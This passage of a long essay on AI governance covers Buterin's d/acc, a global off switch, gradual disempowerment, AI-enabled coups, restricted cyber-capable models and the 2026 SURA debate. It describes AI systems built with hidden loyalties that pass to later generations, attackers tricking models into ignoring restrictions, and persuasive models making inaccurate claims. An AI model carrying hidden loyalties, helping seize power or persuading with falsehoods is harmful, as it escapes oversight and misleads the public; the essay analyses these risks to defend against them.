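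Buterin's proposal for a global off switch seems inconsistent with his support for decentralization. But the officials who control the switch cannot tell anyone what to do with AI or exempt their friends from a pause. A church running an open model on its own two desktop computers could keep using it while the largest companies' data centers stood idle, so a pause would temporarily narrow the gap between the strong and the weak. Buterin contrasts his proposal with Leopold Aschenbrenner's plan for the United States to win a decisive lead and then force limits on China. If limits are necessary, he would rather "limit everyone on an equal footing".

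A body that can stop most of the world's AI by withholding its signature can also threaten to do so, and might demand large concessions in return for signing. The switch also works only while few companies can make advanced chips, because if anyone could make them, someone would sell them without the lock. The proposal therefore depends on a concentrated industry that a decentralist would otherwise want to break up. A government that controlled a chip factory could still make unlocked chips for its army, although Buterin hopes random inspections would make this difficult.

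Buterin calls both liability and the switch temporary stopgaps. He expects that a laptop will probably be able to do in about five years what a supercomputer can do today. A pause is useful only if people build defenses during it, which makes the proposal more consistent with d/acc than it first appears. But the proposal also implies that dispersed defense cannot always protect people in time, and that they may need a central authority in an emergency.

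### Paying for defenses

By 2025 Buterin was arguing that d/acc needs public funding as well as persuasion, since a project that gives up central control loses many of the usual ways to make money. He accepts that quadratic funding often became a popularity contest, which rewarded visible applications and neglected the obscure software they depend on. The Optimism blockchain project uses another system, which relies on a small group of experts and tends to favor people who know them.

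His latest proposal is "deep funding", in which jurors compare how much two projects contributed to a third. If they judge that one software library contributed three times as much to a vaccine project as another, and the vaccine project passes 40,000 dollars back to the two libraries, the first receives 30,000 dollars and the second 10,000. Jurors aren't asked how much a project is worth to humanity because people answer such questions badly. In a well-known study, people offered about 80 dollars to save birds, whether the number of birds was 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000.

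The jurors face far too many comparisons to answer them all, so they answer a small random sample. Anyone may submit an AI model that predicts the rest, and the final figures come from the weighted mix of models that best matches the jurors' answers. No single AI company controls the outcome, and each juror has time to think.

This could pay for defenses that nobody notices, but it does less for people the jurors overlook, because the models learn to imitate the jurors. British jurors in 1780 would probably have funded better locks for warehouses before anything that protected African villages from raiders, and an accurate model would have repeated that judgment thousands of times.

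### More people who could destroy the world

Even if people use a pause well, some dangers may have no defense. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and gray ones, which do some harm. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. If physicists in the 1930s had discovered that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from a battery, some glass and a piece of metal, any bright student could have destroyed a city, and no government could have confiscated all the glass.

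Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from committing even the worst crimes, and no mechanism reliably settles global problems in which vital national interests are at stake. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade.

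If everyone gets more capable technology, so does the apocalyptic residual, the people who would destroy civilization if they could. If they are one person in a million, there are about 8,000 of them worldwide. Moral progress would not help much, since Bostrom suggests that halving the residual might reduce this kind of risk by only 5 or 10 percent. Nobody knows in advance how many people it would take to destroy civilization with a new technology. Suppose the number is between 1 and 10,000, with each order of magnitude equally likely. That range spans four orders of magnitude, and halving the residual reduces it by about 0.3 of one, because log₁₀ 2 is about 0.3. Halving it would therefore save civilization in about 0.3 / 4, or 7.5 percent, of cases.

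Bostrom supports speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, which is the "differential" part of d/acc. But he thinks this would not be enough if attack keeps its advantage even after every technology has matured. The only general protection he can find is much stronger policing and global governance. As an extreme example, he imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag", a necklace with cameras and microphones that sends encrypted recordings to software that interprets them. He does not claim that the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, and he says little about the drawbacks of such surveillance because people already know them.

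Buterin cites the freedom tag as an example of the permanent appeal of central control. He replies that the danger often comes from the center. He says that research funded by several governments may have started the Covid pandemic, and that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus spreads through the air. If good defenses are open to everyone, leaving power dispersed is safer, and people have less reason to ask for a protector.

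He illustrates this with a story set in 2042, in which a new virus fails to spread although only about 60 percent of people follow basic precautions. Some invented figures show how that could work. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others, and air filters in buildings cut this to 1.5. If 60 percent of people take precautions that prevent 60 percent of the infections they would otherwise cause, the figure becomes

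1.5 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.6) = 0.96

Each infected person now infects fewer than one other on average, so the outbreak dies out without anyone having to track down the people who ignored the advice.

This is a good reply about viruses but a poor one about Bostrom's easy bombs, since no filter protects a city from a nuclear explosion. The disagreement depends on which kinds of technology remain to be discovered, which neither writer can know. They could agree on some narrower measures. Bostrom suggests, for example, that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that individuals would not need their own synthesis machines. These companies would have to know what their customers order, but could do so without monitoring their beliefs.

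General surveillance would be disastrous for most moral minorities. Samuel Sharpe, an enslaved Baptist deacon, planned the Jamaican revolt of 1831 at prayer meetings, where a freedom tag would have recorded every word. Bostrom mainly has in mind crimes that more than 99 percent of the population strongly opposes, but if the Jamaican authorities had chosen whom to ask, more than 99 percent might have strongly opposed freeing slaves by force. If the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, people may have to choose between keeping moral contest open and surviving, at least until someone invents a defense.

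### How a small lead grows

Wide access to AI doesn't keep power dispersed if those who start ahead can use it better. Buterin's *Balance of power* begins with many people's fear of big business, big government and the mob. He argues that two things used to restrain large organizations: they became clumsy as they grew, and their knowledge leaked out as employees changed jobs and rivals copied their products. Automation now makes large organizations easier to run. Companies can also sell the use of proprietary software while keeping control of it, so a product can spread around the world without its buyers learning how to make or change it.

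The remaining factor is economies of scale, which let an organization with twice the resources make more than twice the progress. In Buterin's example, an organization twice as strong as its rival this year might be 2.02 times as strong next year.

That sounds harmless, and Buterin doesn't work out how fast such a lead would grow. One way to extend his example is to count the lead in doublings. A lead of 2 to 1 is one doubling, 4 to 1 is two and 16 to 1 is four. A lead of 2.02 to 1 is log₂ 2.02, or about 1.0144 doublings, so the gap has grown by 1.44 percent. If it grows by the same percentage every year, then after *t* years the lead is

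2^(1.0144^*t*) to 1

The lead passes 4 to 1 in about 50 years and 17 to 1 within 100. Its growth keeps accelerating because a larger lead brings a larger advantage. To hold the lead at 2 to 1, diffusion would have to close about 1.4 percent of the logarithmic gap each year.

The result changes a great deal if the stronger side pulls away faster.

| A 2 to 1 lead after one year | Years to reach 4 to 1 | Years to reach 16 to 1 | Share of the gap that diffusion must close each year |
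|---|---|---|---|
| 2.02 to 1 | 49 | 97 | 1.4% |
| 2.2 to 1 | 5.4 | 10.8 | 12% |
| 2.5 to 1 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 24% |
| 3 to 1 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 37% |

People changing jobs might close 1.4 percent of the gap a year, but closing 37 percent a year would probably take laws that force leaders to share what they have. The short lag of open models behind closed ones suggests that knowledge about AI still spreads quickly, but data centers don't spread with it. The calculation also leaves out alliances. Three rivals, each half as strong as the leader, are together stronger than the leader if they can agree to act.

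Buterin's main remedy is to force more diffusion. He mentions the European Union's requirement that phones use a common charging port, bans on non-compete agreements, and software licenses that require anyone who distributes a modified program to share its code. He also suggests taxing products according to how proprietary they are, with no tax on companies that publish their technology.

Where the law does not help, he recommends adversarial interoperability, a term he takes from the writer Cory Doctorow. It means building something that works with a dominant product without its maker's permission, such as an ad blocker or an alternative app for a social network. A moral minority that depended on a hostile network could then filter and arrange posts as it liked without persuading everyone else to switch networks. But Facebook sued Power Ventures, a small company that let people use several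 social networks in one place, and won. Adversarial interoperability is much safer where the law protects it, but the strongest companies have the most influence over the law.

Buterin also proposes a moral rule that people who build things should try to have a large effect and empower others, but should not become a hegemon, a power that can dominate everyone else. He means this as a middle way between condemning all ambition and admiring whoever wins. A project can follow the rule by sharing its knowledge widely, or by designing its product so that its owners cannot use it to control people. The rule allows a moral view to win everyone over, since persuasion leaves others as free to act as before.

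British abolition is a hard case for the rule against hegemony. After 1815 Britain was close to being a hegemon at sea, and it used that position to stop other countries' slave ships. Rough equality between states had achieved much less. At the Congress of Vienna in 1815, eight powers jointly condemned the slave trade but left each government to decide when to end it. Buterin could answer that British sea power had protected the trade for most of the previous century, and that nobody could have counted on Parliament to change its mind. For every hegemon that has suppressed a great wrong, several have probably spread one, so the rule may be right on balance. It would still do harm, mostly to the victims of existing wrongs.

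### Losing influence without a conqueror

The rule against hegemony assumes that the danger is someone gaining dominance. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how people could lose most of their influence even if nobody set out to take it. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because people steer them on purpose, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. Companies and rulers also need people to work, pay taxes and fight, so they can't neglect them too badly. This need is easy to overlook because it has always existed.

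Kulveit and colleagues point to governments funded mainly by oil revenue, which can ignore most citizens as long as they keep the army and the elite content. AI could put every government in that position by doing the work, generating the tax revenue and staffing the police.

This can happen even if every company's AI faithfully follows its owner's instruction to stay competitive. A company that replaces its staff with AI can undercut one that doesn't, so the others copy it or fail. Every owner gets what he asked for, but together they produce an economy in which hardly anyone earns a wage. Giving everyone instruction-following AI would not prevent this and could speed it up, since more capable competitors put more pressure on each other. The rivalry that decentralists rely on for protection causes the harm in this case.

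The Jamaican revolt of 1831 began largely as a strike. Enslaved people planned to stop working after Christmas unless they received wages, which put pressure on the planters because they needed someone to cut the cane. If machines had cut it, the planters would have had less reason to own slaves, but the slaves would also have lost their leverage. The planters could then have freed them while keeping all the land and owing them nothing.

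Boycotts would weaken in the same way. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the American economy. If a tenth of consumers with average spending stopped buying everything they could do without, perhaps half their purchases, total sales would fall by 3.5 percent. If consumer spending were only 7 percent of the economy, the same boycott would reduce sales by 0.35 percent. Elizabeth Anderson's theory of moral progress relies on pressure that the powerful can't ignore, and much of that pressure comes from people withholding what others need from them.

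Moral argument might survive and even flourish. Kulveit and colleagues compare the future of human culture to the situation of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists now produce remarkable work and reach wider audiences while their communities have little influence on the states around them. People could likewise argue about justice more freely than ever, with almost no effect on how people run the economy or the government.

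One institution may not be able to rescue another. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, for instance, citizens who once supported the government with their taxes would depend on it for money and have less power to bargain with it.

Kulveit and colleagues argue only that people would have even less protection if nobody needed them, not that present societies are just. Being useful to the powerful is a poor guarantee of decent treatment, since slave economies needed their workers and still worked many of them to death.

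They suggest limits on what AI may own or decide, taxes on the revenue it generates, faster democratic procedures, and AI delegates that could represent people as quickly as the systems around them operate. They expect the limits to be mostly stopgaps, because a country that adopts them alone may fall behind others. They say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan.

The gradual disempowerment scenario depends on AI development continuing while people lose influence. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption that accounts of gradual disempowerment share, stated or not. That assumption could fail if tens of millions of people who had lost their jobs but could still vote elected a government that stopped AI development. But they would have to act while their votes still counted and while AI still seemed to be making many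 people richer.

Buterin partly agrees with Kulveit and colleagues. He says that people who want to decentralize AI without favoring defense have no good answer to the danger that humanity will lose power to AI. He still favors AI that extends people's abilities, and would encourage it by making users liable for the damage their AI causes. Liability would add the expected cost of that damage to the cost of using autonomous AI. But if an autonomous system did the same work for a tenth of the cost of a person with tools, most companies would pay for the damage and keep the system.

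### Where dispersal helps

Spreading AI works much better against attempts to take power by force. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways advanced AI could let a ruler do without soldiers and officials who might refuse orders. A president could replace soldiers with machines loyal only to the president. The head of an AI company could build hidden loyalties into systems that the army later buys, and each generation of AI could pass them on to the next. A few people could also keep the best AI for themselves and use it to plan a coup or design weapons. Davidson and his co-authors estimate that a leading company could run between a million and ten billion copies of its AI by 2030 if AI becomes about as efficient as the human brain.

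Davidson and colleagues propose several remedies that disperse power. Armies should buy AI from more than one supplier, and no single person should command enough military AI to stage a coup. AI companies should share their best systems with several independent groups. Governments should avoid merging AI projects into one unless that is necessary to reduce some other risk. Dividing control of military AI is not enough alone, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces did not intervene. Outsiders must also be able to check the systems for hidden loyalties, which they can do only if their own AI is nearly as good as the company's.

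They would like companies to publicly release AI for strategy, forecasting and political campaigning where possible, since it is most dangerous when only one side has it. They are more careful about AI that finds security flaws, because both attackers and defenders can use it. Where a public release is too risky, they would give access to trusted groups such as auditors, legislators from several parties, journalists and officials of friendly governments.

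Dispersing power that widely could prevent a coup without helping a moral minority. Colonial Jamaica had a governor, an elected assembly, courts and a militia that often quarreled with one another, but enslaved people controlled none of them. A group whose claim most people reject is also unlikely to appear on anyone's list of trusted groups. Preventing a coup still matters to such a group, because a ruler with a perfectly loyal army could end every moral contest at once.

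### Good values or good bargains

Even if power stays dispersed, people may not use it well. *Convergence and Compromise*, by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill (Forethought, August 2025), starts from the view that a very good future is a narrow target, which people will probably miss unless some of them aim at it. The essay considers two ways they might reach it. People could largely agree on the correct moral view and want to act on it. Or only some people could come partway to that view, and groups that still disagreed could trade with each other. Moorhouse and MacAskill think trade is the more likely route.

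Trade can help a minority that cares a lot about something that matters little to everyone else. Suppose keeping animals in cages saves producers 10 billion dollars a year, and the 1 percent of people who object to cages earn a trillion dollars a year between them. The objectors could spend 1 percent of their income to pay every producer to stop, without changing anyone's mind. The British Parliament did something similar in 1833, when it agreed to compensate slaveholders for abolition. A moral view can improve the world this way while remaining unpopular, so bargaining may sometimes achieve what a decentralist expects from moral contest.

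Such trade also encourages extortion. Once people know that someone will pay to empty cages, they have a reason to build more. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* warns that if groups make such threats and carry out some of them, the future could lose much of its value or become worse than nothing. A majority could also outlaw the trade, or one group could gain enough power to take what it wants without paying.

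Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* gives a further reason to keep power dispersed when many people share a goal but each cares about it only slightly. Suppose 1,000 people have a dollar each, and each values a dollar spent on relieving distant suffering as much as a cent spent on herself. None of them would give her dollar alone. If they all agree to give, each loses a dollar but gets 1,000 × $0.01, or $10, worth of what she wants. A dictator with the same values and all $1,000 would gain only a cent's worth from each dollar he gave, so he would keep the money. In most of the cases Forethought checked, spending on shared goals rose when people could coordinate and power was widely distributed.

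The shared goal might be bad, however, and coordination would then give it more funding. In 1750 many Britons would have given money for the glory of the empire before they gave any to end slavery. Bargaining also counts only those who have something to offer. Enslaved people could not buy their freedom from Parliament, and animals cannot buy theirs, so both have had to depend on other people who already cared about them. Trade does not explain how those people came to care.

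## The 2026 dispute over restricted models and trusted laboratories

A group can use AI to argue, bargain or defend itself only if someone gives it access. In 2026 some models became so good at breaking into computers that companies and the US government began to choose who could have them. By autumn the people who worried most about AI were arguing about whether anyone deserves to be trusted with that power.

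### How access narrowed

In April, Anthropic kept its Mythos model from wide release because it could carry out cyberattacks. Andrea Miotti, who campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, describes what followed in the online magazine Persuasion. The Trump administration set up voluntary reviews of AI models before release. Anthropic then released a scaled-back version of Mythos called Claude Fable 5, and the administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had to disable both, perhaps because it couldn't quickly tell which of its users were foreign.

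Access came back in stages. Around the start of July, more than 100 American institutions could use Mythos again, according to *The Once And Future Fable #5*, an issue of Zvi Mowshowitz's AI newsletter. The public still had neither Fable 5 nor OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mowshowitz calls the arrangement an "ad hoc licensing regime". The public soon had strong models again, and by December Mowshowitz was mostly using a newer one, Claude Opus 5.5.

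The case for releasing a model in stages is that defenders need time to repair their software before attackers learn to exploit it. Some people compare dangerous models to guns and say that a good guy with one can stop a bad guy with the same one. Mowshowitz replies that if both have the same model, things have already gone wrong, because defenders need to be ahead.

Moral minorities rarely appear on lists of trusted groups, even when the lists are drawn up honestly. A British list in 1830 would have included Lloyd's, where underwriters had insured slave ships, but probably not the Baptist chapels of Jamaica. A rule based on nationality would have hurt the abolitionists too, since the English abolitionist Thomas Clarkson learned much of what he first knew about the slave trade from a book by Anthony Benezet, a Quaker in Philadelphia.

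### Limiting uses or limiting users

In October the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model with open weights and weakened hacking skills. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* reports that the company removed cyber-related material from the model's training but kept its general coding skills. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81.0 percent, while a similar version trained with that material scored 90.5 percent. Nobody has independently verified those results. The weakened model still beat its predecessor, so Moonshot slowed the spread of hacking ability but did not stop it.

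Vitalik Buterin praised the decision. According to the Argentine site iProUP, he considers discriminating between uses much less serious than discriminating between users. He wants the world to have as much time as possible to review old code, and to prove mathematically that new code is correct, before the most powerful cyberattacks arrive. He expects that if people handle this first wave of danger badly, every interaction with AI will require an identity check, and society will have second-, third- and fourth-class citizens, ranked by credentials and nationality.

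A limit on what a model can do applies to police officers and dissidents alike, whereas a limit on who may use it usually favors people the authorities already trust. But a limit that applies to everyone can still affect some people more than others. Censorship is a limit on what a model can do, and a Chinese model that won't discuss the Tiananmen massacre won't discuss it with anyone. The lawfulness rule that would have kept AI from helping the Jamaican rebels would also have applied to the planters, whom the law already favored.

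Open weights make such limits easier to get around, as Perplexity's version of R1 showed. Someone could presumably teach Kimi the skills that Moonshot left out, but they would have to supply the missing material themselves.

Moonshot's removals also hurt defenders, who look for flaws much as attackers do. In the earlier example of a program with 100 flaws, an attacker can use only those that the defender has missed. Moonshot's two scores can be treated, unrealistically, as the chances of finding any given flaw. If both sides search equally well, the stronger model leaves about 9 usable flaws (100 × 0.905 × 0.095) and the weakened one leaves about 15, so spreading the stronger model would be safer. But if defenders are only half as likely as attackers to find each flaw, because they have old systems and small staffs, the stronger model leaves about 50 usable flaws and the weakened one about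 48. Moonshot's restraint therefore helps slightly as long as defenders are well behind. Buterin thinks they are, and his argument for limits would weaken as they caught up.

How long they have depends partly on how far open models trail closed ones. In July the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the previous model, Kimi K3. According to iProUP, it scored 32.2 percent on ExploitBench, a test of offensive skill, while the leading closed American models averaged 76.2 percent. That gap is large, but it can't be converted into months. Epoch AI estimated that open models trailed by about four months in AI generally. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, estimated about six months in *Open Questions On Open Weights* and wrote that the industry expected open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within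 a year.

The delay before open models catch up helps only defenders who can use the closed model in the meantime. Suppose open models trail closed ones by six months and a hospital needs four months to repair its software. If the hospital gets the closed model on the first day, it finishes with two months to spare. If it has to wait for an open model, it starts on the same day as the attackers and remains exposed for four months. Limiting early access to a short list of trusted users therefore wastes much of the delay, especially for hospitals and charities in other countries.

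Holding a lead in AI can still help outsiders if those who have it share what they learn. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that several American security agencies issued a joint statement in early December on recent advances in cryptography and cybersecurity. The agencies, along with Amazon, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and other companies, urged everyone to move quickly to post-quantum cryptography, encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Mowshowitz thinks some of AI's new abilities could have terrifying consequences if closed American models did not have a large lead. The warning was public, so both banks and dissidents who rely on encrypted messages could act on it.

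### Stay and race, or stop and warn

Alexander defended a much larger kind of head start that autumn in his essay "Against SURA". But in August he had written that open weights are the only way for an AI to truly belong to its user, and that they might make the difference between free farmers and "corporate serfs". He was neutral about banning them and thought they probably wouldn't last.

SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". Its supporters think that companies which take the danger of superintelligence seriously should stop building it even if their rivals carry on. Employees should quit and tell the public why, and countries should restrict AI without waiting for others. Alexander prefers to keep what he calls Plan C available. As Buterin summarizes it, Plan C has four steps:

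1. Safety-minded companies race ahead and widen their lead over the rest.
2. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they agree on a pause among themselves.
3. They use the pause to make one AI as safe as possible.
4. They release it at the last moment before less careful companies catch up.

Alexander's first choice is a global pause, which he calls Plan A. According to Mowshowitz, who summarized and criticized the essay, Alexander doubts that a pause will happen and thinks people should support one while preparing for Plan C. If the most careful researchers all quit, the leading companies would be less careful when it mattered most.

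Whether he is right depends heavily on how well Plan C would go. In the table below, which uses invented numbers, a campaign for SURA raises the chance of a global pause from 20 to 25 percent but makes Plan C somewhat less likely to succeed. If there is a pause, people have a 90 percent chance of surviving.

| | Chance of a pause | Survival under Plan C | Overall survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist, no campaign | 20% | 75% | 78% |
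| Optimist, campaign | 25% | 70% | 75% |
| Pessimist, no campaign | 20% | 10% | 26% |
| Pessimist, campaign | 25% | 9% | 29% |

Optimists should oppose the campaign and pessimists should join it. Alexander is an optimist by these standards, since he puts the overall chance of doom at 25 percent and thinks a really good version of Plan C would work at least 90 percent of the time. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that it was "extremely wild" to expect one side to solve alignment with a lead of six to twelve months.

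Mowshowitz is less sure than Habryka, but he sees several ways the chance of disaster could exceed 90 percent. Alignment might be too hard to get right on the first try, or the laboratories might know how to do it and still do it badly. Even a well-aligned superintelligence might be fatal, since nobody has a good plan for what to do with one. He accepts that people should prepare for both plans, but he doubts that a modest campaign would hurt Plan C at all. He argues that governments and the remaining staff take the danger more seriously when employees resign and explain why. He also rejects Alexander's suggestion that safety advocates have reached a consensus in favor of SURA.

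His moral objection is that someone who helps to build a thing that might kill everyone needs an extremely good reason, and "someone else would do it anyway" is not one. British slave traders used the same excuse when they told Parliament that France and other rivals would take over the trade if Britain gave it up.

In 1807 Parliament ended the British slave trade unilaterally and then spent decades raising awareness. The traders' prediction was partly right, and Britain needed its navy to stop even some of the foreign slave ships, which supports Alexander's argument. But Britain could leave the trade and keep its navy, whereas a laboratory that stops building AI soon loses its lead. Parliament also risked less by being wrong about its rivals, since a French slave ship did not threaten to kill everyone in Britain.

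### Buterin's reply to Alexander

Buterin has looked up to Alexander since his teens, but *Contra Scott on SURA* (28 November 2026) uses Alexander's earlier essays to argue against Plan C. Buterin claims only medium confidence in his conclusions. He thinks Plan C amounts to the same thing as the plan of people who openly want America to dominate. Supporters of both plans believe that powerful AI is dangerous and that they are the good guys, so they conclude that they should build it first.

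In one of those earlier essays, Alexander compared ways of winning a dispute to weapons. A punch hurts just as much when a bad person throws it, and emotional speeches worked for Hitler as well as for Martin Luther King. Logical debate is an "asymmetric weapon", because under ideal conditions it is stronger in the hands of people who are right. People who use any other weapon can win only by coincidence. Buterin's application of this to AI seems to run as follows:

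1. Nearly everyone who seeks a decisive lead in AI believes that their own values are good.
2. The lead is just as powerful if they are mistaken.
3. If everyone who feels sure of being right races for the lead, speed and money decide the winner, and the best values win only by coincidence.
4. Open argument gives better values at least some advantage.
5. So people should rely on argument instead of a decisive lead, however sure they feel.

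Even if premise 4 is true, a small advantage is worth little in a single dispute. Suppose the better moral view has a 55 percent chance of winning each round, and the rounds are independent. If the first round settles the matter for good, the better view wins 55 percent of the time. If there are 101 rounds, it wins most of them about 84 percent of the time. A small advantage therefore helps much only if the contest stays open, and Plan C would give one small group the power to close it. But if the better view's chance in each round is only 45 percent, a longer contest makes it less likely to win, and it wins most of the 101 rounds just 16 percent of the time.

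Buterin also doubts that most conflicts have a right side and a wrong side. He quotes a Chinese podcast about the block size war, a bitter dispute among Bitcoin's users over how much data each block of transactions should hold. The podcast describes the deepest kind of tragedy as a collision between two just causes, one of which must die for the other to survive. He reasons that if the average conflict were like this, people who showed their opponents no mercy would often destroy something good, and their pursuit of justice would be hard to distinguish from selfishness.

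Slavery was not a conflict of that kind, but many of its defenders thought it was. Abraham Lincoln observed in 1865 that both sides in the American Civil War read the same Bible and prayed to the same God, yet he fought the war to the end. The slaveholders should have followed a rule against forcing one's own idea of justice on other people, and Lincoln should not have, but neither could have worked out from the rule which of them should give way. The rule guards people against overconfidence, but it also leads some who are right to hold back.

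Alexander could answer that he is trying to prevent extinction because it would end every argument, and that Plan C is only his second choice. He could add that Buterin's appeal works only on the conscientious. He could say it would be excellent if every company stopped, but that if only the careful ones did, careless companies would take the lead.

EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) describes what amounts to Buterin's reply. If several laboratories followed Plan C, they would race each other. Each would start to see the others' speed or weaker safeguards as a threat, and to stay ahead it would become more secretive and trust fewer people. This is plausible, since Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety concerns and the two companies have been close rivals ever since.

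As an alternative, Buterin suggests a "transparent sandbox", in which different jurisdictions physically hold different parts of a model's weights, so that no single organization controls a complete copy. This would make the model harder to steal or use to seize power. But it would not change the values the model had already learned, and the governments holding the parts could all agree to neglect the same moral minority.

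### Does argument favor the truth?

Experiments on AI persuasion give some reason to doubt premise 4. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had almost 77,000 people in Britain talk with one of 19 language models, which tried to change their minds about one of 707 political issues. They also checked the accuracy of more than 466,000 of the models' claims. Additional training made models up to 51 percent more persuasive, and changing their instructions made them up to 27 percent more persuasive. Tailoring the arguments to each person made little difference.

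The most persuasive models filled their messages with factual claims, but the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate. The most persuasive combination moved opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, and roughly 30 percent of its claims were inaccurate. More than a third of the persuasive effect remained a month later.

In this experiment, models could persuade people with a large amount of apparent evidence, some of which was wrong, whereas Alexander expected the side that is right to have more evidence to present. The results don't show that false claims persuade people better than true ones. A model that has to produce many claims may run out of good ones, and nobody can check twenty of them during a short chat.

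Hackenburg and colleagues followed this in June 2026 with *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, which found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. A fraudster could presumably use such AI as easily as a charity could, so it seems more like a punch than like Alexander's ideal debate.

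In the 2025 experiment, however, nobody argued the other side, and two-sided debate seems to do better. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues had two models defend opposite answers to questions about a story that the judges had not read. Human judges chose the right answer 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent without a debate. The judges also did better when the debaters were more persuasive. This is encouraging for Buterin, but every question had a correct answer in the story, and the debaters could quote passages that the judges knew were genuine. Britons arguing about slavery could have checked the death rate on a plantation in a similar way, but no record could have settled whether an enslaved person's life mattered as much as their own.

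Together, the experiments strengthen Buterin's case for spreading AI but weaken his reason for trusting argument. If AI can persuade people of almost anything, a side with much better AI may win whether or not it is right, so its opponents need AI that is nearly as good. But equal AI would only remove the stronger side's advantage, without giving one to the better view. That advantage would have to come from debate in which both sides can check each other's facts, or from hearing the people who are wronged.

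### Many systems checking each other

Ramez Naam, a computer scientist and science fiction writer, expects safety to come from many competing AI systems. He was born in Egypt under a dictatorship, and his father learned how much the government had lied only after moving to the United States and reading uncensored books. Naam fears concentrated power more than anything ordinary users might do with AI. Like Yann LeCun, he compares AI to the printing press, and he notes that in 1501 Pope Alexander VI ordered control of the presses because they could spread evil as well as good. Naam thinks the pope had good reason to worry about the Church, since Martin Luther soon used printing against it.

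In the interview *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (2 November 2026), Naam argues that defenders of software will probably have the advantage in the long run, but he expects attacks to get worse first. He also says many current attackers use closed models, which they trick into ignoring their restrictions. Keeping weights secret therefore gives defenders less time than the gap in test scores suggests. Naam says that competition between several closed laboratories is already much safer than a monopoly and that open weights add further protection, but he does not think every model has to be open. He sees no strong reason why one company would end up with the whole market, because customers can switch between models easily.

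He would like developers to use each other's AI systems to check each other. This could be very effective if the systems made different mistakes. Suppose a company has given its model a secret loyalty, and each of ten outside systems has a 20 percent chance of missing it. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If they all have the same blind spot, the chance is still 20 percent. Jiang and colleagues found similarities between models from different companies, which suggests that the real chance is somewhere between these two figures, though they tested writing, not security.

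Naam says he would change his mind "if I really believed" that an AI model by itself could pose a material risk of extinction. He deserves credit for naming a condition, but it is a narrow one. The process that Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which people gradually lose their influence, would involve thousands of models with no single one responsible, so it would not meet the condition even if it ended badly. In *Two AI Futures to Choose From* (2026), Naam also puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks AI is too powerful for a plural world, and asks for extremely strong evidence instead of hypothetical cases. That is a sensible demand for most technologies, because people can correct their mistakes, but the strongest evidence that a model could kill everyone might arrive too late to be of use.

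*Two AI Futures to Choose From* offers a choice between one supposedly perfect AI, built first by the most trustworthy people, and a messy world with many AIs. Much of the 2026 dispute was about a third possibility, in which many developers all have to slow down.

### A slowdown with many developers

*AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from the AI Futures Project, predicted that a race to superintelligence would lead to extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. In July 2026, the group's *AI 2040* described a future that the group recommends but does not expect to happen. In this scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. All AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders.

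The group's reasons are close to Buterin's. It argues that even if a company aligned its AI, a handful of people would control the world's only superintelligences for some months, and some of their options would amount to taking over the world. The group guesses that the heads of the leading companies know this and carry on because each considers himself the lesser evil. Alexander wrote some of the text, so he and Buterin largely agree about what would be best, though they disagree about what to do if it doesn't happen.

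The deal has to work between governments that expect each other to cheat. Alexander, in *Introducing Plan A*, explains the mechanism:

1. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few factories can make.
2. They trace existing chips through sales records and the power use of data centers. The group estimates that they could find 98.5 percent.
3. They move these chips to licensed data centers, where inspectors from the other country can monitor what the chips are doing.

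The delay can't last forever. Treaties collapse, and Alexander notes that the nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. A government that hid the remaining 1.5 percent of its chips might build a decisive weapon with them, although the group calculates that this would take more than ten years. Chips and algorithms also keep improving, so a university's computers may one day train a dangerous AI. At that point nobody could verify a deal, and Alexander concedes that preventing such progress entirely could require "authoritarian-seeming interventions".

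Many readers thought the plan already required a global surveillance state. In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander replies that the rules resemble those for controlled medicines such as Xanax, whose makers and sellers must register and submit to inspections. He guesses that the chip rules would raise prices by a few percent. His reply is good as long as dangerous AI needs a huge data center, because inspectors would visit factories and large companies and have little reason to watch private citizens. It gets weaker every year as the necessary hardware shrinks.

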